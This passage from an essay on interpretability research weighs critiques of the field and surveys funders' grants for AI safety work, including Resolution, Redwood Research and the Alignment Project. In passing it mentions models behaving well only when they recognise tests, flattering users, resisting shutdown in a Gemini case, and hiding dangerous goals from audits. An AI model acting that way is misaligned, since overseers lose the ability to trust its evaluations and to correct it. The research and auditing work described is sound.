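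Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. One popular method produced maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

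That verdict dates from May 2025. Anthropic has since used steering to show that a model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on the model recognising the tests, so the verdict now seems too harsh on audits. It still fits the attempts to prove all-input claims about language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, and amplify or suppress them to make a model more honest or harder to attack. This is close to the steering that pragmatic researchers already use, so they are arguing more for moving resources between kinds of work on internals than for abandoning that work.

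An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), targets Olah's plan to list a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A model's awareness of its own situation could be dangerous, but the features behind it might include ones that represent the date, the location and what the user needs, and a model without those would be less useful. The essay notes that researchers had already labelled neurons in vision models automatically, but this hadn't changed how anyone makes those models more robust.

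It also predicts that if Google DeepMind ever found deception in a model, the company would probably do so by ordinary prompting. The Gemini shutdown case and AuditBench partly support this, but prompting was less helpful with evaluation awareness.

*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues more generally that the quickest way to predict what a complex agent will do may be to run it in its actual environment, in which case studying its internals offers no shortcut. ARC's results on random networks show that shortcuts exist for some networks. It is much less clear whether they exist for a trained model that interacts with people and computers. The essay does accept that less detailed models of such a system could make some reliable predictions.

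In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford (2025) replies to sceptics like these without naming them. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up. He is also reluctant to dismiss any field outright, having seen neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central. A funder can't tell from these examples how many other unfashionable fields stayed that way.

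Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. He notes that OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's flattery without, as far as the public knows, identifying a single circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on a massive programme of adversarial testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects the tests to start failing as models enter higher-stakes settings. That is a good argument for long-term research on internals, but it doesn't show how much of that research should aim at all-input claims.

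### What funders and laboratories have done

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals don't show how much goes to all-input work.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of this depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money will fund work towards "higher-confidence alignment" or towards finding evidence of obstacles. This is the largest recent funding commitment to rigorous work, but higher confidence need not mean a claim about every input, and Resolution's methods go well beyond interpretability. Its chief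 scientist, Geoffrey Irving, discussed its portfolio of neglected research bets in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed.

Coefficient Giving has also approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for work on controlling models that may be misaligned. Coefficient Giving is therefore supporting both theory and practical safeguards.

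In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. The areas it marked as favourites included practical uses of model internals and methods of estimating misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. It set a higher bar for more transparent model designs and for entirely new ways to align superintelligence, and it asked that work on features look beyond sparse autoencoders.

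The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that Resolution's founders describe as a £30 million programme. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The project lists estimating the probability of rare, dangerous behaviour among the areas it wants to support. According to CIFAR, one of its Canadian grants will fund work applying standard statistical tools to failure rates too low for ordinary testing to observe, which would support distributional claims.

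Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research, is closer to the auditing side. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* invited proposals for new ways to detect and mitigate deceptive behaviour in AI models. The *Funder Bulletin* estimates that the foundation will spend about $20 million on AI safety in 2026. The figure is uncertain partly because the foundation did not publish the total for an earlier call that year.

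| Funder | Grant or call | Sum | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million | Rigorous, higher-confidence alignment research |
| Coefficient Giving | Tsimerman's institute | $10 million at first | Bring top mathematicians into AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | Over $70 million in two years | Scale up its existing work |
| Open Philanthropy | 2025 research call | About $40 million | 21 areas, including estimates of rare misbehaviour |
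| Alignment Project | International research fund | £30 million | Alignment research, including estimates of rare misbehaviour |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2026 interpretability call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detect and mitigate deception |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has dropped complete reverse engineering, while ARC expects to grow rapidly. Work on ambitious theory is moving towards philanthropically funded non-profits, and the companies that would have to write the safety cases are mostly paying for methods they can use now. If the theory succeeds, its developers will still need access to frontier models to apply it.

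### What would change a funder's mind

Christiano says that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. A funder could therefore agree on tests now and check the results in 2027. The most encouraging result would be a mechanistic estimate that beats sampling on trained networks with several layers, since ARC's best results so far are for random networks. A useful worst-case bound for a whole language model, even a tiny one, would also justify more funding.

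The computing power needed to explain networks of different sizes may be more informative than any single success. Suppose an automatic method needs 10 times as much computing power to explain a 1,000-parameter network as training it took, and 100 times as much for a 10,000-parameter network. If that trend continued, explaining a billion-parameter model would take ten million times as much as training it, and a funder should move the money elsewhere. If the ratio stayed near 10, Christiano's riskier bet would look much better.

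Funders could test the case for waiting by giving AI systems a problem that people have not solved, such as the one posed by ARC's 432-parameter network. If the systems solved it with little help, funders should spend more on computing power and on people who can check the results. If they succeeded only after people had broken the problem into precise steps, that would favour hiring people now to do the same for larger networks.

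Audit results also affect the case for funding all-input work. If a released model turned out to have a dangerous hidden goal that several good audits had missed, the case would be stronger, even if researchers were no closer to proving all-input claims. If audits kept finding such goals in models trained to hide them from the auditing methods used, a funder would have less reason to pay for a guarantee.
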